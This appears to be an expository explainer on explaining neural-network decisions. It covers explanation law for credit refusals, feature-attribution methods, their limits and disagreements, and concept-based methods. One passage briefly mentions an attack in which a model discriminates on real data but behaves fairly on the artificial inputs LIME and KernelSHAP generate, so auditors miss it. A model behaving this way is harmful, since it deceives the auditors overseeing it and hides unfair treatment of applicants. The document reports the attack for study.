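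When a loan applicant is refused, comparing them with people just above the pass mark seems better than comparing them with the average of all applicants, since the applicant wants to know what separated them from someone who got the loan. The average suits someone who wants to know how this applicant differs from the rest.

### What the answer is for

A developer debugging a wrong answer already has a natural foil, the correct answer. A good baseline is a similar input that the network handles correctly, because the developer can then focus on the differences between the two inputs. Developers can also work with internal features and long lists, because they need to find the fault, not hold the whole explanation in their heads.

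Someone contesting a decision needs to know which entries the network used and what value it had for each. An error in the file is the simplest ground for a challenge, and attribution scores alone won't reveal it. The debt in the loan example would get the same +1.2 whether the bank had recorded it correctly or copied it from another customer's account.

Scores are also a poor guide for an applicant who wants to change the outcome. In the loan network, savings contributed only +0.2 to the refusal, and raising them to the typical 0.5 would not have been enough to get the loan. Raising them above 0.7 would have secured it with no other change, as would raising income above 0.4 or reducing debt below about 0.73. An altered input that would have led to a different decision is called a *counterfactual example*. Which example is useful depends on the person. Years at an address can't be increased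 by next month, and whether it is easier to earn more or owe less depends on the applicant's circumstances, not on the network.

An auditor compares many decisions, so must keep the output and the baseline fixed. Otherwise, two identical applicants could receive opposite explanations because one was measured against the baseline (4, 3) and the other against (7, 1), and the auditor might mistake the difference for unequal treatment by the network.

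### What the law requires

Laws that require explanations settle some of these choices and leave others to the explainer. As of December 2026, the main American and European rules call for different kinds of explanation.

Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the specific principal reasons for a refusal, and they can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. According to the CFPB's commentary, they must include every principal reason and accurately describe factors they actually considered or scored. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The resulting list is a feature attribution that gives only the top-ranked inputs, without their numbers, and it doesn't have to include a causal story.

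This is hard to apply to deep networks. Both of the CFPB's methods assume that each factor has its own score, but in the loan network the effect of income depends on the debt. The CFPB also accepts any method with "substantially similar" results, but a lender would have to argue that its attribution method qualifies. Four inputs are tied at +0.2 behind debt and income, and a list of four reasons has room for only two of them. A story that merges all four into "less settled than is typical" would be more accurate, but a lender might hesitate to use it because the reasons must relate to the factors actually scored.

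The CFPB issued two circulars that gave lenders guidance on AI. The first, from 2022 and summarised by Mondaq, confirmed that using a black-box model did not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In the second, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons weren't the real ones. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty to give specific and accurate reasons remains in the regulation and the commentary. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which concerns the statement of reasons.

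The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision about them. The leading case on what that phrase requires is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score. According to the Austrian court handling the case, that score showed very good credit standing, which would contradict the assessment used to refuse her.

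That court had appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose the formula, CK's value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice instead held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. For profiling like CK's, the court added, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

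This is closer to a narrative account than to a table of scores, though counterfactual statements could replace the narrative. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful, although the judgment includes no test for faithfulness. For the loan applicant, a suitable answer might list the six entries, explain that the network weighs debt against income and sets the result against how settled the applicant is, and add that an income above 0.4 would have led to approval.

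SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that a revised directive on consumer credit, which has applied since 20 November 2026, lets borrowers request a clear explanation of a credit assessment and a review by a person. Borrowers have this right if the assessment involves automated processing, even when a person signs the refusal.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person makes the final choice. Its text, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, entitles people to a clear account of what part the system played in the decision and what the decision was mainly based on. It applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based on the output of certain high-risk systems. Leaseurope, a trade body, notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The organisation that used the system must give the account, not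 the one that built it. The account needs to be a narrative that covers the organisation as well as the network, because no attribution method can show whether an employee saw the score, what else they considered and whether they could overrule it.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the main obligations for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the delay includes the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The right may therefore have taken effect before the high-risk category it depends on. Until a court or regulator resolves this,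 a borrower who has been refused credit can more safely rely on the GDPR or the consumer credit directive.

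## Scoring the inputs by their contribution

After choosing an output and a baseline, an explainer still needs a rule that assigns one number to each input. The table for the refused loan came from one such rule, and other common rules give different numbers for the same network and applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the main rules into a shared notation, in which *f* is the output to explain, *x* is the input with *d* features, and *x*′ is the baseline. In the loan network, *f* is the margin between refusal and approval, which is 2.4 higher for the refused applicant than for the typical one.

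### Slopes and removals

The cheapest rule is the *gradient*, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the slopes for all the inputs, however many there are. For the refused applicant, the slopes are 6 for debt, −4 for income and −1 for each of the other four inputs. A tiny rise in debt therefore raises the margin by six times as much, while a tiny rise in income lowers it.

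The explainer can turn slopes into contributions by multiplying each slope by its input's distance from the baseline. (With a baseline of zero, this is the common method *gradient × input*.) This gives 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 for debt, −4 × (−0.2) = 0.8 for income and 0.2 for each of the others. These add up to 3.4, which is 1.0 too much. The calculation assumes that the slopes are the same all the way from the typical applicant, but neuron A is at zero there, so debt and income start with no slope.

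Gradients can also understate an input's contribution. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises from 0 to 0.993 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. At *x* = 1 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.034, so the gradient makes the only input look irrelevant. Gradients work best for questions about very small changes, or as a quick first look at a network that takes a lot of compute to run.

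*Occlusion* replaces one input with its baseline value, leaves the others alone and records how far the output falls:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

Resetting the debt to 0.5 takes neuron A to zero and lowers the margin by 1.6. Resetting income lowers it by 0.8, and resetting each of the other inputs lowers it by 0.2. The total of 3.2 is again too high, because part of the effect depends on both the high debt and the low income. Resetting either one removes that part, so occlusion counts it twice.

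Occlusion takes one run of the network per input and needs no access to the weights. Because it actually changes the input, each score exactly measures the effect of that change. For a photograph, the explainer usually slides a grey patch across the image. But the network may never have seen grey patches in training, so it may respond to the patch itself rather than to the loss of what it covers. Occlusion is a good choice when inputs can be removed cleanly, such as sentences in a document, and the question is whether removing one would have changed the output.

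### Sharing out the whole difference

*Integrated Gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, produces scores that add up correctly. It averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here α is the fraction of the way along the line. In the loan network, neuron A stays at zero for the first 38% of the way and is active for the remaining 62%. Debt therefore gets 0.3 × 6 × 0.615 = 1.11, and income gets −0.2 × −4 × 0.615 = 0.49. At each small step, the output changes by the sum of each input's slope times its movement. Adding up all the steps gives the whole change, $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called *completeness*.

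Programs approximate the integral with 20 to 300 points, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of inputs, which makes the method practical for large images and long texts. The method needs a network with usable gradients. It also relies on the straight line being a sensible path, though the line may pass through half-faded images unlike anything in the training data.

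*Shapley values* come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the inputs could switch from their baseline values to their actual ones. If debt switches before income, debt adds 0.8 to the margin and income then adds another 0.8. If income switches first, it adds nothing, and debt then adds 1.6. The averages are 1.2 for debt and 0.4 for income, as in the original table. In general,

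$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *N* is the set of all inputs, *S* is a set that has already switched, and *v*(*S*) is the output at that point. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before input *i* in a random order. Shapley proved that no other formula meets four conditions at once: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal scores, an input that never affects the output gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores.

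| Input feature | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 6 | 1.6 | 1.11 | 1.2 |
| Income | −4 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.4 |
| Each of the other four | −1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | – | **3.2** | **2.4** | **2.4** |

An exact calculation must consider every combination of inputs, which takes 64 runs for the loan network but more than a million for a network with 20 inputs. SHAP, a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, makes this manageable. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations, and TreeSHAP computes them exactly and quickly for models made of decision trees. Shapley values are most useful for tables with a modest number of meaningful columns. For a deep network with thousands of inputs, they are slow to compute or approximate.

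The scores also depend on what it means for an input to be absent. Suppose a file lists an applicant's debt in both euros and dollars, and the network uses only the euro figure. If the program replaces absent inputs with values drawn independently from other files, the dollar figure gets a score of zero. If it instead draws values consistent with the inputs still present, each figure determines the other, so the two share the credit equally. The independent version is better for debugging because it describes what the network uses, but it also gives the network impossible files, in which the two debt figures disagree, and the network wasn't trained to handle those. The consistent version describes what each entry reveals about the likely output, which is closer to the sense in which race could "explain" a risk score computed without it.

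### Local models and heat maps

LIME explains a decision by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. It switches random subsets of the inputs off, runs the network on each altered version, and fits a weighted linear model to the results:

$$\min_{g}\; \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here *z* is an altered input, *g* is the linear model, π gives more weight to altered inputs close to the original, and Ω penalizes *g* for having many terms. The coefficients of *g* are the scores. KernelSHAP follows the same procedure without the penalty, using weights chosen so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

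LIME's scores depend heavily on the weights. With equal weight on all 64 combinations in the loan network and no penalty, LIME gives debt 1.2 and income 0.4. With nearly all the weight on versions that differ in one input, it gives 1.6 and 0.8, which are the occlusion scores. No single setting is correct. The linear model may also fit poorly. In the equally weighted case, it predicts a margin of 0.2 for the applicant, but the real margin is 0.4. An explainer should report how well the linear model fits.

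LIME needs only to query the network, typically hundreds or thousands of times, and its penalty can limit the explanation to a few words or image regions. However, Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on both LIME and KernelSHAP in which a model discriminates on real data but not on the artificial inputs these methods generate. An auditor relying on either method could miss the discrimination.

*Grad-CAM* is specific to convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of grids called channels. Each channel contains the activations for one learned pattern at every position. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the *Z* positions in channel *k*, uses that average to weight the channel, adds up the weighted channels and removes negative values:

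$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad L_p = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p\Big)$$

$A^k_p$ is the activation of channel *k* at position *p*, and $L_p$ is the brightness of the heat map at that position. The program then enlarges the map to the size of the image.

Averaging the slopes can highlight the wrong place. Suppose one channel has two positions, left and right, with an activation of 2 at both. If the slope is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, the average is 0.5 and both positions get a brightness of 1, although a small change on the right has no effect. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies slope and activation at each position before combining the channels, which gives 2 on the left and 0 on the right. This problem doesn't occur in networks that average each channel and then apply a single linear layer, because their slopes are equal at every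 position.

Grad-CAM takes only one forward and one backward pass, so it is a good way to check quickly whether the animal or the snow behind it led to the answer "wolf". It can't assign credit to individual pixels, and its scores don't generally add up to the output.

### Both needed, or either enough

Suppose a bank's program looks for two warning signs, *x* and *y*, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. One version flags an application when both signs are present (AND, *f* = *xy*), and another flags it when at least one is (OR, *f* = *x* + *y* − *xy*). An application has both signs, so both versions flag it. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are:

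| Method | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Shapley values | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

For AND, the slope with respect to *x* is *y*, which is 1 at the application but averages ½ along the path from the baseline. For OR, the slope is 1 − *y*, which is 0 at the application and also averages ½ along the path. The Shapley calculation gives all the credit to the second sign added under AND and to the first under OR. Each sign comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a credit of ½ in both cases.

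A reader can't tell from the Integrated Gradients or Shapley scores whether both signs were needed (AND) or either was enough (OR). An applicant who wants the flag removed has to correct one sign in the AND case and both in the OR case, so a narrative has to include which case applies. Gradients and occlusion distinguish the two functions, but under OR they give both causes the same score as an irrelevant input. They fail in the same way on language models with backup layers.

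An *interaction index* adds a score for the pair. The simplest is the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR. A positive value means the inputs have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative value means they partly duplicate each other. The Shapley–Taylor index combines this value with individual scores. With two inputs, each input gets the effect it has alone and the pair gets the rest, so AND gives each input 0 and the pair +1, while OR gives each input 1 and the pair −1. With more inputs, the pair's score is an average over the orders in which inputs can be added.

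Integrated Hessians, a version based on second derivatives, gives each input ¼ and the pair +½ for AND. For OR, it gives each input ¾ and the pair −½. The indices give scores of different sizes but with the same signs, and the sign is the part used in a narrative.

The Shapley–Taylor index distinguishes the two networks in the loan example, which an applicant with only the table couldn't tell apart. In the original network, high debt alone contributes 0.8, low income alone contributes nothing, and the pair contributes 0.8. In the second network, where the inputs add, the corresponding scores are 1.2, 0.4 and 0. Pair scores take much more work to compute when there are many inputs, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs.

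### Scores for language models

A text of several hundred words has far too many possible interactions to test one by one. To narrow the search, *SPEX* (2025) relies on the observation that a small number of interactions often drives a language model's output. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also uses the observation that when a large group of words has a strong joint effect, its smaller subgroups usually do too. In samples from two tasks, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one member from a strong interaction were also among the strongest.

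Their method masks random sets of words, runs the model on each version and trains a collection of small decision trees to predict the outputs. It then extracts an interaction coefficient for each set of words *T* from the trees:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S \cap T|} f(S)$$

where *S* runs over all the sets of words that could be left unmasked and *n* is the number of words. For two inputs, the coefficient of the pair is a quarter of the simple interaction score, so it is +¼ for AND and −¼ for OR.

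Butler and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, question answering and image captions, with models of up to about 8 billion parameters. The method reproduced the outputs for masked inputs about 20% more faithfully than a linear model with one score per input, and it needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. It still takes a lot of computation, with up to 16,384 runs for one text of 256 words in their experiments. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the full set, which is far fewer than all possible combinations but still far too many for a short narrative explanation.

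Generated text raises a different difficulty, because the output is a sequence and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. One solution, used in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), is to score the prompt against the log-probability of the whole answer:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token *t*. An explainer can also explain one token at a time, but the scores then have a different meaning.

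*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) illustrates how attribution scores depend on which tokens can receive credit, using a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of it goes to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on short answers to 120 questions and found that the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, many of which carry no content. Someone investigating an invented fact in a summary might wrongly conclude from such scores that the source document had little influence on the error.

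Smaller choices also affect the scores. Nguyen ranked the prompt's tokens by their contribution to a possible next token's probability, and again by their contribution to its log-probability. The rank correlation between the two rankings was only 0.47, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones, even though probability and log-probability rank the possible next tokens identically.

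Integrated Gradients can also lose its completeness in these models. Nguyen tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks changes abruptly as the calculation moves from the baseline to the real input, and slopes don't capture these abrupt changes. With 200 steps, the sum of the scores typically differed from the true change in output by 47%, compared with 17% when Nguyen held the choice of subnetworks fixed. The scores still had some value, since deleting tokens in the order set by the scores beat random orders for 91% of the outputs tested.

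Several methods are designed for generated text. ContextCite (discussed by Nguyen and by Butler and colleagues) fits a sparse linear model, as LIME does, to score parts of the supplied context. FlashTrace (*Tracing the Evidence*, 2026) scores a whole span of output, then takes the credit assigned to earlier generated tokens and passes it back, for a limited number of steps, to the tokens that influenced them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds a table of every token's influence on every later token and averages it into sentence-to-sentence scores, which are easier to read for long reasoning. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and Maliha (2026) combine second derivatives with a measure of the information lost when a token is masked, and report better faithfulness than existing methods.

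For long documents, ContextCite's passage scores are the easiest to check, because the explainer can delete a passage and rerun the model. Token scores are most reliable when only a few tokens matter. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found that every competing method deteriorated sharply on film reviews, where the sentiment is spread over many words, although the paper's own method held up. Evidence spread over many words seems to be hard for scores as well as for causal narratives.

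### What the scores cannot settle

People often read a positive score as advice. If low income contributed +0.4 to a refusal, it seems to follow that earning a little more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be no better than a guess for any method that is both complete and linear. *Complete* means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline:

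$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

where *X* is drawn from the baseline, which may be a single input. *Linear* means that if the network is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The idea of the proof fits in a small table. Take two networks that respond to income in different ways and suppose that the other inputs simply add to the margin. The entries are income's part of the refusal margin, with straight lines between the points:

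| Income | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (the applicant) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 (the baseline) | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| **Score for income** | **+0.4** | **+0.4** |

Linearity means that only these columns affect the score, and completeness means that the score is the value at 0.3 minus the value at 0.5, which is +0.4 for both networks. Yet a small rise in income makes refusal less likely in Network 1 and more likely in Network 2. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours one might want to distinguish, and for any score. A flexible network can behave as required near the applicant and still produce the required score, because its output can vary as needed between the applicant and the baseline.

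Suppose someone uses the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about the network. Let *sensitivity* be the probability of answering "yes" when the truth is yes, and *specificity* the probability of answering "no" when the truth is no, each taken for the network on which the person does worst. The theorem is then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and a coin toss already achieves equality. It assumes that the possible networks include simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. It covers *recourse*, which asks whether to raise or lower an input to get a better result, and the detection of *spurious features*, such as whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

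A worst-case theorem might not matter if training never produced the worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They found the true answers by changing one input at a time within 10% of its range, then tested whether the scores predicted them. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did better than chance on images.

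Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the task precisely and then querying the network directly. To find out whether a higher income would help, one can raise it and run the network again. Their harder example tests whether a 5% change in ten pixels that may form a watermark can move the output by more than 1%, in a network whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to catch over 90% of the cases where it can, without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together, so the question must be narrow.

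The theorem limits what people can infer from the scores of methods that have the two properties it concerns, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do. The scores keep their literal meaning, so +0.4 is still a correct share of the difference between the applicant and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem by presenting it as showing that no method can have a small set of desirable properties at once. It doesn't apply when the network is known to be simple, and all the common methods recover a linear model exactly. It also doesn't cover methods that lack either property, such as gradients, which are always right about sufficiently small changes. Nguyen points out that it doesn't cover Integrated Gradients on a mixture-of-experts model either, because completeness fails there, though that is no reason to expect better answers.

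### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several methods on one decision and get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 who regularly used such tools, and 21 said they had often run into this. The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures:

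| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* inputs that appear in both lists |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that match in both position and sign |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders over a chosen set of inputs |
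| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both methods put in the same order |

The comparison covered six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. On a neural network trained on seven facts about each defendant in the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when scoring whole regions, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 when scoring pixels.

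Two methods can disagree and both be correct, which makes some of this less alarming. On the COMPAS data, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. The loan network suggests why. Its gradient for income is −4, because more income would lower the margin, while its Shapley value is +0.4, because this applicant's low income raised the margin. Both values are correct, but with *k* = 2 the two methods have a sign agreement of only 0.5, despite perfect feature and rank agreement.

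*GRANITE* (2026) names two other sources of disagreement: how methods treat interactions and how they treat correlated inputs. The AND and OR functions illustrate the first, and the debt in two currencies illustrates the second. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that settings within a single method can also change the result. Methods that agree can still all be wrong, so agreement is a poor goal in itself. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more. This may make the scores less confusing, but it doesn't show that they are faithful.

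The same attribution method can rank inputs differently for different models. Across 20 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same prediction for the same case. In 76.8% of these comparisons, the models differed on at least one of the three most important inputs, and in 8.0% they had none of the three in common. Sex might be among the top three for one model but not for another, so an audit could raise a concern about the first and miss it in the second. A substitute model may therefore explain the original model's decision incorrectly, even when it makes the same decision.

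People often settle conflicts between attribution methods by rule of thumb. Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who encountered such conflicts at work what they did. Seven used personal rules, such as preferring the more recent method; five had no clear way to decide; and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

Sarpong and Commey recommend a more systematic procedure. The explainer should check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same units, then compare their baselines and how they treat absent inputs. The explainer should then rerun each method with more samples or steps to see whether the difference is only approximation error. Any difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement between the methods.

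A disagreement between methods with different assumptions can reflect the model as well as the assumptions, contrary to Sarpong and Commey's further claim that it reflects only the assumptions. If the inputs make separate contributions that add up, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give the same scores for a given baseline. When their exact scores differ, some inputs must interact. In the loan network, occlusion gives debt a score of 1.6 and the Shapley value is 1.2, which is a reason to calculate the interaction between debt and income.

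If a choice still depends on which method is right, the explainer should test that choice on the network. For the refused applicant, every method in the comparison ranks debt above income, but none shows how much either would have to change to reverse the refusal. Running the network a few times with altered values would show that.

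## Explaining a decision through human concepts

A heat map for the answer "zebra" may show that the animal's flank mattered, but not whether its stripes, colour or outline did. Most people would explain the answer with the concept "stripes", which doesn't apply to any single pixel. To explain a decision through concepts, the explainer has to find out whether and where the network represents a concept, and how that representation affects the output.

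### A direction for stripes

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that works on an already trained network and lets the user define a concept with examples.

The explainer collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. In some of the experiments, 30 images from a search engine were enough for a concept. The explainer runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and fits a linear classifier that separates the striped set's activations from the random set's. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this surface and points to the striped side.

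The next step is to measure how the zebra logit changes when the activations move a little in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v$$

Here *a*(*x*) is the layer's list of activations for image *x*, and *h* is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra logit. For a two-neuron layer with gradient (2, −1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), *S* = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for this image.

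Suppose the explainer repeats this for 100 photographs of zebras and *S* is positive for 83 of them. The TCAV score is then 0.83. The score depends only on the signs of the slopes, so it would still be 0.83 if the 83 positive slopes were all +0.01 and the other 17 were all −5, although the average slope would be −0.84. The explainer should therefore report the sizes of the slopes too. The score also describes the class "zebra", not any one decision. For a single photograph, the explainer has only that photograph's *S*, which may be negative even though the class's score is high.

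Any two sets of photographs produce some direction, even if neither has a theme. Images of one class often have similar gradients, so a meaningless direction can score 0.9 by chance. Swapping the two random sets reverses the direction and turns 0.9 into 0.1, so meaningless directions average about 0.5. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the concept's direction many times, typically 500, each time against new random photographs. They keep the concept only if a statistical test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. Scores between 0.80 and 0.86 would pass, as would scores that stay near zero, which mean that the concept counts against the class.

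TCAV's result, like an attribution, depends on which output is being explained. In the loan network, if settled applicants have the same debts and incomes as everyone else, they differ only in neuron B, so the direction for "settled" is B's axis. The slope along that axis is +2 for the approval logit and zero for the refusal logit. Someone who ran TCAV only on the refusal logit would wrongly conclude that being settled does not affect refusals.

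### Predicting the concepts first

TCAV depends on the network having learned something close to the concept. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) removed that dependence by building the concepts into the network. A *concept bottleneck model* has two parts. The first, *g*, predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and the second, *f*, predicts the decision from that list alone, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Training requires concept labels for every example, but using the trained model doesn't.

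Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts. *Independent* training fits *f* to the true concept labels. *Sequential* training fits *g* first and then fits *f* to its predictions, mistakes included. *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{decision}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$$

where a larger λ gives more importance to the concepts. One task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3 through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 bird species through 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

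| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 82.5% | 90.7% (linear classifiers on its activations) |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on birds by two to seven percentage points. The last column shows that linear classifiers recover the attributes less accurately from a network that was not trained to predict them. This is a reason for caution about TCAV, which relies on such classifiers.

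The main attraction is that a user can correct the model. Suppose *f* computes the grade as 2 × joint narrowing + 1 × bone spurs, and *g* predicts 0.5 for narrowing and 0.9 for spurs, giving a grade of 1.9. A radiologist who recognises the "spur" as a flaw in the image sets it to 0, *f* runs again, and the grade falls to 1.0. This also yields the counterfactual explanation that the model would have given a grade of 1.0 without the supposed spur.

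In simulations on the X-rays, replacing two predicted concepts with their true values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. But when Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the X-rays, putting in the true values slightly increased the error, because joint training had adjusted the concept predictions too far towards predicting the grade. The value labelled "bone spurs" no longer represented bone spurs, and *f* had learned to rely on what it represented instead.

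### Information that leaks past the names

*Leakage* occurs when a concept model's decision uses information that the concept names don't express. It can happen even when every concept looks right. Suppose a model gives crows 0.91 for "black wings" and ravens 0.97. A user reads both as "yes", but the part of the model that predicts species from these scores can use the difference to tell the birds apart.

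In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters for the same bird photographs by training ordinary classifiers on the attributes human annotators recorded for each photograph. The best classifier reached 37.5% accuracy, while popular concept models exceed 70%. Each image was annotated by only one worker and the annotations contain mistakes, so 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit on the accuracy possible from the named concepts. But the gap is too large to attribute to those concepts without further evidence.

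The attribute accuracy of almost 97% is also less impressive than it seems. Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote, so if most crows had black wings, every photograph of a crow was labelled as having black wings. These labels match annotators' records for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, partly because legs and tails are often out of view. A model can score far above 82% only by recognising the species and filling in its usual attributes.

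To find leaks, Saralajew and colleagues trained a new classifier on a model's concept scores alone and compared its accuracy with the model's. They tested a bottleneck model and a *concept embedding model*, which represents each concept with a list of numbers and shows the user a single score.

| Model and labels | Model's own accuracy | From the concept scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, one label set per species | 72.6% | 69.0% |
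| Embedding, one label set per species | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| Bottleneck, labels for each photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| Embedding, labels for each photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% |

In the last row, 15 points of accuracy came from information that the user never sees. A classifier trained on the hidden lists recovered all of that information and reached 68.6% accuracy.

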